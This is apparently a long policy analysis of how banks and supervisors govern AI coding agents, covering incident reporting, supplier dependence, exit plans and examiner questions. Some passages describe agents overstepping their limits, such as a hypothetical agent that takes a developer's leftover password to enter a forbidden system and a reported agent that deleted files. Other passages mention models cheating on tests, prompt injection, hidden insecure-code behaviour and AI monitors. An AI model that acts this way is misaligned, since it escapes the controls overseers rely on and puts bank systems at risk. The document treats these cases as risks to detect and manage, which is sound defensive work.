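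Under the European timetable, a bank that classifies the incident 23 hours after becoming aware of it has one hour to report, while a bank that takes 25 hours has four, because a separate provision covers late classification. A bank would be unwise to delay on purpose, since it would have to explain the delay to its supervisor. A pending EU proposal would let companies file reports under DORA and several other laws through a single entry point, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

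American service providers must themselves notify affected banks as soon as possible after determining that an incident has materially disrupted a covered service for four or more hours, or is reasonably likely to do so. OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) explains that the notice goes to a contact the bank has chosen or, if it hasn't chosen one, to its chief executive and chief information officer. At the invented bank, neither executive is likely to know which teams use the agent, so the bank should choose a contact who does.

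The duty covers only services under the Bank Service Company Act, and it is unclear whether that Act includes companies that sell coding agents. Some commenters wanted the agencies to extend the duty to any company with access to a bank's customer information or systems, which would probably have included these vendors, but the agencies declined. Even a covered vendor might not have to notify the bank after its agent deleted the bank's files, because the vendor's service would have been running normally.

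### An unauthorised action that does no harm

Suppose the savings agent cannot run a test because it lacks a password. It finds one that a developer left in a settings file, uses it to open the payments test system, copies a missing setting and finishes the task. The agent has now entered a system that nobody allowed it to use, even though the rounding change is correct, no customer data has left the bank and nothing has stopped working.

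The bank would not have to report this in the United States. The agencies originally proposed counting violations of a bank's security policies as computer-security incidents, which would have included the agent's action. Some commenters supported this, but many objected that such violations would hardly ever be serious enough to need prompt notice. The final rule dropped policy violations and requires actual harm, so a near miss counts only to the extent that it causes harm. Even then, the bank has to report it only if the disruption is material.

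In Europe, the answer depends partly on whether the access was malicious. The criteria in DORA's incident rules, set out in Springlex's *Criticality of services affected* (2024), are whether an incident affected systems that support critical or important functions, affected a supervised financial service, or involved successful, malicious and unauthorised access. The agent's access was successful and unauthorised, but nobody intended harm, and a test system probably doesn't support a critical function. If an attacker had used prompt injection to send the agent there, the access would arguably have been malicious, even with the same password and the same result.

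Banks have found this test hard to apply. In a question published by the European Banking Authority, the submitter asked whether an incident must meet all three conditions or just one, and warned that the second condition alone could make almost every incident at a regulated firm major. The introduction to the rules on EUR-Lex joins the conditions with "or", which suggests that one is enough, but the rules also use thresholds such as the number of clients affected. An action that affected no clients would probably not count as major.

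There is a good case for leaving such events out of urgent reporting. If one in 1,000 tasks at the invented bank involved a harmless breach of the rules, the bank would have four a day, or about 1,000 in a working year. Supervisors could not do much with a separate notice of every breach from every large bank. But with totals from fifty banks, a supervisor might notice before a serious incident occurred that a new model had started to look for passwords. A short quarterly count, broken down by model, would take much less work than individual notices.

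The count would depend on somebody at the bank noticing what the agent did. The developer has the result they wanted and little reason to check how the agent got it. The reviewer sees the changed code but not the use of the borrowed password, and the payments test system recorded a valid login. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that unexpected actions that serve an agent's assigned goal may be hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can grow if the agent keeps working in the bank's systems.

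The bank's security team has the best chance of noticing when an agent uses a password it shouldn't, if the agent has its own identity. The team can set an alert for any use of a developer's password from a machine where an agent is working. It can also plant a few fake passwords in settings files. No approved task would need them, so if one were used, the team would know that an agent or an intruder had been looking for passwords.

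## Depending on a few AI companies and being able to leave

A bank can control its coding agent well and still lose access to it, because a supplier can change owners, have a dispute with another supplier or receive a government order. With coding agents, concentration risk covers three dangers: one bank may lose its tool, many banks may lose the same tool at once, or many banks may have the same flaw in their code because one model wrote it. The third can happen even if the model never stops working.

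Third-party risk management prepares a bank fairly well for losing its own tool, because the bank can line up a replacement in advance, but it helps less when many banks lose the same tool. Suppose 50 similar banks get their coding models from three AI companies. The largest company serves 25 banks, the next serves 15 and the smallest serves ten. If the largest company's service stops and all its customers had planned to switch to the next one, that company has to serve 40 banks instead of 15. Each bank's plan looks sensible on its own, and only someone who has read all 25 plans could see the problem. Managing vendors one at a time also does almost nothing about a flaw that a model repeats in many banks' code, because a bank can't see the code the model has written for other banks.

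OSFI warns that AI failures could have "correlated impacts across institutions". It suggests that banks assess how easily they could move or replace their AI services, and report material concentration risks to their boards. That helps each board decide how much to rely on one supplier, but it doesn't show anyone how much banks as a group depend on the same suppliers.

### The models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026

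Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release in the second week of June 2026. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export its Fable and Mythos models or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order led it to shut off access for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the letter arrived in the afternoon and that Anthropic said the same day that both models were offline.

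Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic restored the model on its own products first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". A bank that used the model through a cloud company might therefore have waited longer than one that dealt with Anthropic directly.

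The order probably had little effect on banks. Fable 5 had been generally available for only a few days, so few banks can have relied on it, and the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models. A similar order would probably do more damage now that banks have had months to build their work around such models.

The invented bank's software company might respond to such an order by switching the agent to an older model over the weekend. On Monday, the payments team would be using a model the bank had not tested on payments code, possibly without knowing it. The bank could prepare by running its 200 test tasks on the backup model as well as the main one.

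The loss would be more serious if the order covered every model the agent could use. In the earlier example, the agent raised the bank's output from 12,000 changes a week to 18,000. If it were unavailable for the 12 working days between 12 June and 1 July, about 14,400 changes would be late. If 5% of them affected critical systems, the bank would have to prioritize those 720. This estimate is based on developers returning to their old pace immediately.

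Customers wouldn't notice most of those delays, because the bank's existing programs would keep running. The worst time to lose the agent would be just after a serious security flaw became public, when every bank had to repair it at once. Both could easily happen together, since governments worry most about the models that are best at finding and exploiting flaws.

A second American supplier may not be a reliable backup in such a case. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But Lawfare noted during the June dispute that the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Banks still can't tell which models are at risk. When Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had not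 published its framework for advanced models, and Conner listed which models it covers among the unknowns. An older, widely used model might be a safer backup than a rival's newest one.

### Limits that apply in one place

A bank can also lose access to a model in one city while keeping it elsewhere. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan Chase removed Claude from the approved models for its Hong Kong staff in June 2026. The reason was the wording of Anthropic's usage terms in the bank's licence rather than the model's performance. *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026) also reports that Goldman Sachs made a similar move in April. Neither report is specifically about developers, but the same terms could affect a coding agent that calls Claude.

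If developers in Hong Kong and New York maintained the same payments program, the bank would have to test two models on it. Under the June export order, if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a British developer in New York could have lost access while an American at the next desk kept it. A bank would then have needed to know its developers' immigration status as well as their location, because US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens.

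### Cursor's new owner and its old supplier

SpaceX bought Cursor on 14 August 2026. Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX's Grok And Cursor?* says roughly 50,000 corporate clients came with it. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because companies belonging to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had broken contracts before. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but said it would not provide future models to Cursor during that period.

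When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). A bank that began switching tools in August may therefore have done unnecessary work, but one that ignored the notice was lucky.

When a bank should have acted depended on how fast it could switch. A bank that needed four weeks could have waited until mid-October to see whether the companies settled, but one that needed 12 weeks was already too late when the notice came out. A bank that has measured its switching time can wait longer before spending money, which is a good reason to test an exit plan even if it never expects to leave.

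Customers could also have kept using OpenAI's models by opening their own OpenAI accounts and connecting them to the editor. A small firm could have done this quickly, but a bank would first have had to investigate OpenAI and negotiate a contract, unless it had already done so.

Customers had much less time in an earlier dispute. In June 2025, the chief executive of Windsurf, another AI code editor, said Anthropic had cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic did not want to supply a competitor. OpenAI's purchase fell through, a different company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. In both cases, a bank's risk came from a contract between two other companies and from a takeover that its vendor had agreed to. A bank could ask a vendor whether its model suppliers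 may cancel after a change of ownership, and how much notice they must give.

The purchase also changed the product. Developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used, according to Ehsan (2026) in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, but it now belongs to a company that makes its own models. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of November and says it rewrote the software from scratch. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reported that developers who call the agent by typing "@Cursor" have until 7 December, a week after the announcement, to change this to "@Build". A bank with the old name in hundreds of automated instructions would have to replace them all in that week. If it had tested Cursor in October, it would also need to test the rewritten version.

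### An exit plan for the invented bank

DORA requires a bank to have a sufficiently tested exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The invented bank needs at least two plans, because losing the AI company's model is very different from losing the software company's agent.

| What the bank depends on | If it loses the model | If it loses the agent |
|---|---|---|
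| The model | Choose another and run the test tasks | The new agent may offer the same model |
| Written instructions for the agent | Retest, since models interpret them differently | Convert to the new agent's format and retest |
| Connectors to the bank's systems | Usually keep | Rebuild, with new credentials and security checks |
| Automated workflows | Keep, but check the results | Rebuild |
| Logs of past work | Keep | Export before the account closes |
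| Staff who understand the code | Needed to check the new model's work | Needed to work by hand during the switch |

The model is often the easiest part to replace, because many coding agents offer several. But agents from two different vendors may call the same model, which leaves the bank with a single point of failure despite having two contracts. The bank should list the models behind its main and backup agents before it counts them as independent.

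Instructions take longer to move to a new model. Suppose each of the bank's 1,200 repositories has a file with instructions for the agent on how to run the tests, which folders to leave alone and how the team writes code. If a developer needs half an hour to check each file with the new model, checking them all would take 600 hours. The bank could start with the 60 repositories that hold critical systems, which would take 30 hours, and check the rest later.

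Vendors benefit from making it easy to switch to their products. Grok Build can import a developer's settings from Claude Code and continue earlier sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). This could save a bank a lot of time, but imported settings may include permissions as well as preferences. If a developer let the old agent run every command without asking, the bank should make sure the new one does not inherit that permission.

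Connectors are harder to move because each one has access to the bank's own systems. The savings team's agent may read tickets, start tests and look up documentation through three separate connectors. For each, the bank has to issue new credentials, check what the new agent can reach and cancel the old credentials. It should also export the session logs before it closes the old account. Otherwise, an investigator may find a faulty interest rule two years later and have no record of what the developer asked for.

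Staff who understand the code may be the hardest thing to replace. Having developers go back to writing code by hand for a while becomes less realistic as the agent writes more of the programs they have to maintain. Some developers may also resist, like those in METR's later trial who held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

To test whether its developers can still work without AI, the bank could plant a fault every few months in a copy of a program that agents mostly wrote, then ask the responsible team to find and repair it without AI. If a fault that would once have taken an afternoon now takes three days, the bank shouldn't count on working without AI. To maintain that ability, it could have developers write some changes to critical programs themselves, or ask them to explain an agent's change before it goes live. Both take time, so the bank would probably do this only for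 programs it can't leave unrepaired.

To test the whole plan, the bank could start by switching off the main model for one team, without warning, for one ordinary day. It would check whether developers could reach the backup, whether their instructions still worked and whether the gateway allowed the new connections. A second test would remove the agent itself for two weeks, because a team can usually postpone difficult work for a day.

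The bank also has to test the backup at full volume. If its backup account allows only 500 tasks a day, the bank would need eight days to complete one day's 4,000 tasks. Even if the limit is high enough, the backup supplier may not be able to meet it when other banks switch at the same time, so the bank should ask whether the supplier reserves capacity for it.

Keeping a second agent ready is fairly inexpensive given its importance. At $40 a month each, 200 licences would cost $96,000 a year, or 5% of what the bank pays for its main agent. Developers with these licences could use it for ordinary work, which would keep its connectors and instructions up to date. The extra investigation and testing would probably cost more than the licences.

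### Open-weight models as a fallback

A bank can also keep its own copy of an open-weight model, which nobody else can switch off. The developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and the bank can run it on its own computers. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control of those numbers once they are public. Most leading models are different because the bank can access them but does not possess them, a distinction Tech Policy Press draws in discussing the June order.

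*The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model*, by the analyst firm Futurum, treats the withdrawal as evidence in favor of such models. It adds that companies with important work tied to one closed provider now face a documented continuity risk. A bank also benefits because a downloaded model changes only when the bank changes it. Test results from January still apply in December, which is rarely true of a model that a vendor hosts.

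For most work, open-weight models are still worse than the leading closed models. The best are some months behind, and the open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests cheated far more often than the best closed ones. To run one, the bank also has to buy or rent expensive computers that may sit idle for most of the year. If it rents them from a cloud company, it still depends on that company.

The bank could reduce the cost by using the open-weight model only for urgent repairs to critical systems. In the earlier example, about 200 of the 4,000 daily tasks involved critical code, so a system that handled only those would need roughly a twentieth of the capacity. Developers would have to review the model's work carefully, but they should do that for critical code anyway.

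Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that the June order would draw the world's attention to these alternatives. American banks have a reason to be cautious. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US supervisors now ask them whether they deploy Chinese-developed technology. Being asked does not mean the technology is banned, but a bank should be able to answer even if a vendor chose the model.

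A bank should consider where a model comes from separately from where it runs. A bank that uses Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code through GitHub, for example, does not send its code to China. The model could still write insecure code, by accident or because somebody trained it to do so in rare circumstances. Ordinary tests would probably catch frequent mistakes but could easily miss behaviour that appears once in 100,000 tasks.

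A Chinese fallback model also carries a legal risk. If the United States banned banks from using Chinese models, a bank could lose its main model to one government order and its fallback to another. The bank could instead choose an open-weight model from Mistral in France or from OpenAI itself. If that model did slightly worse on the bank's 200 test tasks, the bank might reasonably accept that in return for a fallback it could rely on.

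### How the EU and the UK oversee critical providers

An exit plan protects one bank, but many banks can depend on the same company. To address this, the EU and the UK have given authorities direct powers over some technology providers.

Under DORA, the three European supervisory authorities designate providers as critical for the whole EU. They consider how badly a large failure would affect financial services, how important the provider's customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily customers could replace it. They count indirect reliance through subcontractors, so an AI company could qualify even if no bank had a contract with it.

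The authorities draw on the registers that banks submit, so how a bank classifies its coding agent matters well beyond that bank. If most banks decide that their agents do not support a critical function, the AI company behind those agents may never appear in the registers. The authorities could then see it as unimportant even if it supplies models to hundreds of European banks.

The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 providers, including Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. The authorities have to update the list every year, and a company they leave off can ask to join.

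One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer of each critical provider. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the provider refuses to give information or allow an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day. A provider that rejects a recommendation does not face this penalty but has to explain why, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

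Overseers can examine AI models partly through the cloud companies that sell access to them. An overseer could ask Amazon how it chooses the AI companies whose models it offers, and what would happen to banks if one of those models became unavailable. But it couldn't use its powers over Amazon to inspect how Anthropic trains Claude, and those powers wouldn't cover access that a bank buys directly from Anthropic. Google is a partial exception because the same corporate group makes the Gemini models and runs the cloud, although the designated company is the cloud business.

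Designation would not have prevented the June withdrawal, since a European overseer can't overrule the US Commerce Department. But an overseer could have asked in advance how the provider would treat European customers if the US government restricted a model, and how quickly it could move them to another model. An individual bank is unlikely to get full answers to those questions.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party only if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the company's services to financial firms. Their rules, in force since January 2025, require a designated company to map its own suppliers, test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents.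 The regulators can also restrict a company from serving financial firms.

The UK was slow to use these powers. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in the United States disrupted services at Lloyds Banking Group and many other firms. In January 2026, a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had still not designated any companies and urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

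A coding agent may not easily meet the British test. If the invented bank's agent stopped working, customers could still withdraw their money, so an outage alone would do little to weaken confidence in the financial system. The case for designating an AI company would be much stronger if banks also used its models to answer customers, detect fraud and approve payments. The Treasury can consider a company's services together when deciding whether to designate it.

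### When one model writes the same flaw for many banks

Suppose a bank asks its agent to write a program that calculates the renewal date of a one-year savings bond. The program adds one to the year and leaves the day and month alone. This works until a customer opens a bond on 29 February 2028, because 29 February 2029 does not exist. The program may then stop or record an impossible date. A bug of this type helped bring down Microsoft's Azure cloud on 29 February 2012.

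If 50 banks use the same model, it may make the same mistake for many of them, and their programs could then all fail on the same morning. No such failure among banks seems to have been reported yet. But the danger is plausible, particularly for dates and other details that ordinary tests miss, because a model often repeats an error on similar tasks.

A bank can't detect this danger from its own records. As an exaggerated example, suppose each of the 50 banks has a 1% chance of a payments failure each day. If the failures are unrelated, payments would fail at five or more banks on the same day only about once in 19 years. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, payments would fail at all 50 banks together about once every 100 days. Each bank would see three or four failures a year in both cases, but the shared flaw would be far worse for the country because customers and businesses couldn't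 turn to another bank.

Banks have dealt with shared flaws before, such as the serious one that researchers disclosed in December 2021 in Log4j, a free software package that many companies used to record events. Finding every copy was a lot of work, but banks could search for the package by name and install a corrected version. The bond error would be harder to find because it might appear in 50 programs that each name things differently. No single company could issue a repair for them all.

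Leaving the vendor wouldn't remove flaws from code the bank already has, and if the AI company corrected its model, that would affect only future code. Using several models would reduce the danger somewhat, though Sun and colleagues found that all five models they tested copied insecure patterns from surrounding code. If banks buy similar core programs and let different agents extend them, those agents may still repeat the same flaws.

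A bank can make its own search easier by recording which model and version wrote each change. If it learns that a model handled dates badly between March and June, it can look first at the changes that model made in those months. It would also have to record this for suggestions that developers accept in the editor.

When a bank finds a flaw that its coding agent probably also wrote into other banks' code, it could share a short description and a test that exposes the flaw, without revealing its own code. For example, opening a test bond dated 29 February takes a few minutes, and other banks could run that test long before the next leap day in 2028. An industry group or supervisor could also give popular models the same common banking tasks and look for repeated errors.

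## What banks do and what examiners ask

Large banks have given AI coding tools to tens of thousands of developers, and most public information about the results comes from the banks themselves. Ryan Billingsley of the FDIC told a US House committee that banks' uses of AI include code development, according to Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2026). Supervisors asked banks more detailed questions about AI during 2026, but it is unclear how much US supervisors can do about a poor answer.

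### What five banks have reported

In March 2025, JPMorgan Chase's chief information officer, Lori Beer, told Reuters that an in-house coding assistant had made tens of thousands of the bank's engineers 10% to 20% more productive. Building its own assistant gives a bank more control over what leaves a developer's machine, but the bank still has a third party to manage if the assistant calls an outside company's model. A month later, Bank of America claimed efficiency gains of more than 20% for developers who used a generative AI tool.

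Goldman Sachs moved early from assistants to agents. In July 2025, its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told CNBC that the bank was testing Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition. Goldman planned to start with hundreds of copies, which would work under human supervision alongside about 12,000 developers. Argenti hoped the agents would raise productivity by three or four times as much as earlier AI tools had.

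Citigroup reported in October 2025 that AI had performed more than a million code reviews that year and was freeing about 100,000 hours of developers' time a week. A million reviews in nine months is about 26,000 a week, so each review would have to save almost four hours. That seems high, although the weekly number of reviews had probably grown by October. If it had reached 100,000, each review would have saved about an hour, which is more believable.

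ANZ's Copilot trial in Australia is easier to judge because the researchers published their method. The four American banks' headline figures don't show how the banks measured the gains or whether faults increased. Any figure based on developers' own estimates could be too high, as the estimates in METR's first trial were. All four banks' figures are more than a year old, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

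### The controls banks describe

Banks have published less about their controls than about their gains. The fullest recent account is a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the world's largest economies. In it, two trade groups, one for large banks operating in the United States and one for foreign banks' American operations, describe their members' practices (Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, 2026). The letter covers AI agents in general, but most of the controls would work for coding agents too.

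According to the groups, banks separate "bounded" agents, which carry out a constrained process, from more autonomous ones. For bounded agents, banks often rely on ordinary testing and on monitoring the results. For more autonomous agents, banks write down where the agent may act alone, where a person must sign off and how staff can shut it down. Some banks also give each agent its own identity, with permissions based on its role, much as they would for an employee.

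At the invented bank, the savings team's agent might count as bounded because it can only open pull requests. The payments team would need the stricter policy because its merged changes go live automatically.

The groups also report that banks use AI to monitor other AI. People usually check a sample of actions, but a monitoring system can check every one. It can also alert a person when an agent works unusually fast or uses too much computing power. Suppose the invented bank's 4,000 daily tasks involve 30 commands each, for a total of 120,000 commands. A person who checked 1% of the commands would review 1,200 a day. A monitor could check them all, but if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, someone would have to investigate 120 false alarms a day.

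The groups say that banks have found this kind of oversight more accurate than human oversight in some contexts, but they give no figures. In Song's test, AI reviewers missed many planted errors, which is some reason to doubt the claim. The case for an AI monitor is stronger where speed matters, as in the PocketOS deletion, because software can block a command before a person can react.

The letter is less convincing on validation. The groups say traditional validation is ineffective for AI that can give different outputs for the same input, and that banks instead measure performance against the objectives of each use. But repeated test runs can account for varying outputs, and measuring performance against objectives is close to outcomes analysis, which is already part of traditional validation, so the disagreement may be partly about terminology.

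A trade group has an incentive to describe its members' best practices, and readers can't tell from its letter how many banks follow them. APRA's letter to Australian firms, which is based on the supervisor's own examinations, is less favorable.

### Two frameworks that banks can borrow

Since the US model guidance excludes generative AI, banks have looked elsewhere for a method. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Treasury Department issued the first two of six planned AI resources for the sector: a lexicon and the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework.

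The lexicon defines terms such as "agentic AI", which Tandem considers useful because it gives examiners, vendors and employees a shared vocabulary. A bank could also put its definition of agentic AI in a contract and require notice before a vendor adds agentic features to a product that only suggested code when the bank bought it.

The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit set up by financial firms, developed the framework from a general one by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute's framework is voluntary and has 230 control objectives. A questionnaire about how far a bank has adopted AI helps the bank work out which objectives apply.

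NIST's original has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To govern the savings team's agent, the bank would name someone responsible for it. To map it, the bank would record what the agent is for, which systems it can change and which companies supply it. The bank would measure the agent with the 200 test tasks, and manage it by restricting or withdrawing it if the results got worse.

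The framework also covers chatbots and lending models, so a bank must work out many of the details for coding agents itself, including who may approve an agent's pull request. Scaling the controls to a bank's overall AI adoption could also understate the risk. A small bank that used AI only to change its payments code might look like a beginner, even though that one use could do a lot of damage.

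The industry body FINOS publishes an AI Governance Framework that pairs each risk with measures to reduce it. Several of the risks apply directly to coding agents, including prompt injection, tampered tools, unannounced changes to a model, and agents that find and use credentials nobody meant them to have, as PocketOS's agent did.

FINOS lists remedies such as limiting an agent's authority, keeping records of its decisions, and pinning the model version, which means setting an application to use one exact version. The invented bank would probably need the software company to pin the version, and pinning stops working when the AI company retires that version.

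The two frameworks complement each other fairly well. A risk manager could use the Treasury-backed one to assign responsibility for an agent, and an engineering team could use FINOS's to set up the agent's access. Neither is a legal safe harbour, and a bank that follows both still has to decide how many faulty changes it will tolerate before it stops using an agent.

### What American examiners ask

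A source told Reuters in June 2026 that AI now comes up in every bank examination. The Reuters report, which the Daily Record published as *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, cites three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. They said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. At that stage, the supervisors mainly wanted to learn what banks were doing.

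Such a map could easily omit a coding agent, because the agent may edit the program that decides whether a payment breaks sanctions without making that decision itself. If the invented bank listed only the AI that makes or supports decisions, its examiner would not learn that an agent had rewritten the rule for matching names on the sanctions list. The bank should therefore include any agent that can change a program in a higher-risk area.

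Anand and colleagues reported for Reuters that, by October, three leading US regulators were asking specifically about advanced models. The table lists the questions from the two reports and the evidence the invented bank could offer about its coding agent.

| What examiners ask | What the invented bank could show |
|---|---|
| Can the AI reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits? | The repositories and systems each agent can open, with a log of refused requests |
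| Who oversees the AI, and who may shut it off? | The names of the people on duty, and the date they last practised stopping an agent mid-task |
| Do the vendor and its subcontractors meet the bank's own standards? | The software company's audit report, and whatever it can obtain from the AI company |
| Could the bank leave if the vendor had a safety breach? | The results of a test without the vendor's agent |
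| Does the bank use Chinese-developed technology? | The developer and version of every model behind its main and backup agents |
| Can the bank control increasingly autonomous systems? | Each team's autonomy settings, and who can change them |

The question about subcontractors would be the hardest to answer well, because the bank has no contract with the AI company. The other questions depend mainly on records the bank can keep itself.

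Sources in the June report said that supervisors were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. A bank would therefore be badly prepared if it took April's exclusion of generative AI to mean that supervisors would not ask about testing.

European supervisors appear to be putting more weight on how banks recover from failures. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because the two central banks fear AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than expected. An executive at a large European bank told Reuters that major damage was possible within six months. That is one person's worry, not a forecast based on data, but it helps explain why supervisors want banks to be able to rebuild their systems as well as defend them.

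### The OCC's questions in November

The OCC's November framework gives banks a more detailed guide to examiners' questions, with sixteen components ranging from privacy to internal audit. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. An agent's faulty change to a program that calculates interest would therefore count as an operational risk, just as an employee's would, and might also be a compliance risk.

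Its first component concerns purpose. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may record what an agent should and should not do, who may start it, what it can reach and what would lead staff to suspend it. The savings team could write on one page that the agent proposes changes to the interest program but never releases them, that only the team's developers may start it, that it sees only made-up accounts, and that the bank suspends it if it tries to open live data.

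The bank would update this record after a material change. The OCC's summary is unclear on whether a new model counts as one. It would be safer to assume that it does, because a new model can change the agent's error rate even if the agent's purpose and permissions stay the same.

The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an action before it happens. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the agent and must have both the authority and the practical ability to step in. Practical ability is hard to ensure when the agent is fast, because a night-shift engineer with full authority to stop it may be unable to do so in time.

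The framework doesn't bind banks, but Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, that they typically follow this kind of guidance closely. If compliance officers know that an examiner may ask for a record, they will usually want to have it.

### The state examiners' playbook

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella organisation for state supervisors, published its own guide in September 2026, two months before the OCC. The guide contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and a set of risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). It also covers generative AI, which federal model guidance leaves out, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

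States supervise about 79% of American banks by number, but most of those banks are small. The OCC supervises many of the largest, including the main banking subsidiaries of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup, so the playbook won't govern its examinations of them.

Many small banks buy their main banking software instead of writing it. Such a bank might have no coding agent, while its software supplier's developers use one every day. One careless supplier could install the same faulty interest calculation at hundreds of small banks. A list of the bank's own AI tools would not include the supplier's agent, so an examiner could learn more by asking how the supplier reviews AI-written changes before release and whether the bank can delay an update that looks risky.

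A published list of questions is particularly useful to a bank that can't afford a team of AI specialists. The bank could send the questions about suppliers to its software company well before the examination. If the company refused to answer, the bank would have time to record the refusal and add checks, such as running new versions of the software on a copy of its accounts.

A state-supervised bank also has a federal supervisor, either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. The state and federal supervisors could treat the same weakness differently, because the FDIC's new rule on matters requiring attention doesn't limit what a state supervisor may require under state law.

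### How much an examiner can demand

In August 2026, when the OCC and FDIC adopted the rule changing the threshold for a finding, the OCC also changed its examination manuals. Three of the manual changes PwC describes could be relevant to coding agents. Each matter requiring attention must address a single concern. Examiners must substantially rely on relevant validation work by a bank's internal auditors if the audit function has a satisfactory rating. Once the auditors have confirmed that a fix works, the OCC must close the matter without waiting to see whether the fix keeps working.

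A finding that covers a single concern is clearer for the bank, but some weaknesses are dangerous mainly in combination. Suppose the invented bank lets agents use their developers' logins and also lets a second agent approve changes. Either practice alone might look unlikely to cause a material loss, but together they could allow one developer to write, approve and release a fraudulent change to the payments program. An examiner would have to explain that connection to show that either practice was serious enough for a finding.

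Closing a matter promptly also works less well for a coding agent than for most systems. If the bank fixes its review process in January and its internal auditors approve the fix, the OCC has to close the matter, but a model update in March could triple the number of code changes and overwhelm the reviewers again. Relying on internal auditors also assumes that they can assess AI-assisted coding, and APRA found that many audit teams in Australia could not.

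The OCC has also proposed limiting findings based on violations of law. It would generally reserve them for substantive violations, such as those that are repeated or harm customers, and classify many of the rest as technical. A bank must notify its supervisor within 36 hours of determining that an outage requires notice. If an agent caused such an outage and the bank gave notice after 40 hours, a single late notice like this would probably be a technical violation. The OCC could require the bank to correct the problem but could not dictate how.

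Supporters of the new approach argue that it lets banks concentrate on what could seriously hurt them. PwC expects banks to spend less effort on examiners' preferences about process. That would be a benefit, because some preferences could make a bank less safe. For example, if an examiner demanded human approval for every command a coding agent runs, approval could become a formality. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers say some banks have become hesitant about AI after dealing with examiners who did not appreciate its benefits.

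Bowman, at the Federal Reserve, wants lighter supervision of low-risk AI and is working with foreign regulators to emphasise innovation (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Lighter supervision would suit an assistant that suggests website text. The proposal gives little guidance on an agent that edits payment code, because the dispute is largely over who decides which uses are low-risk and what happens when the bank decides wrongly.

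Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants federal regulators to scrap the recent limits on supervisory criticism. She warns that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general have also appealed to Congress for stronger action, Pape reports.

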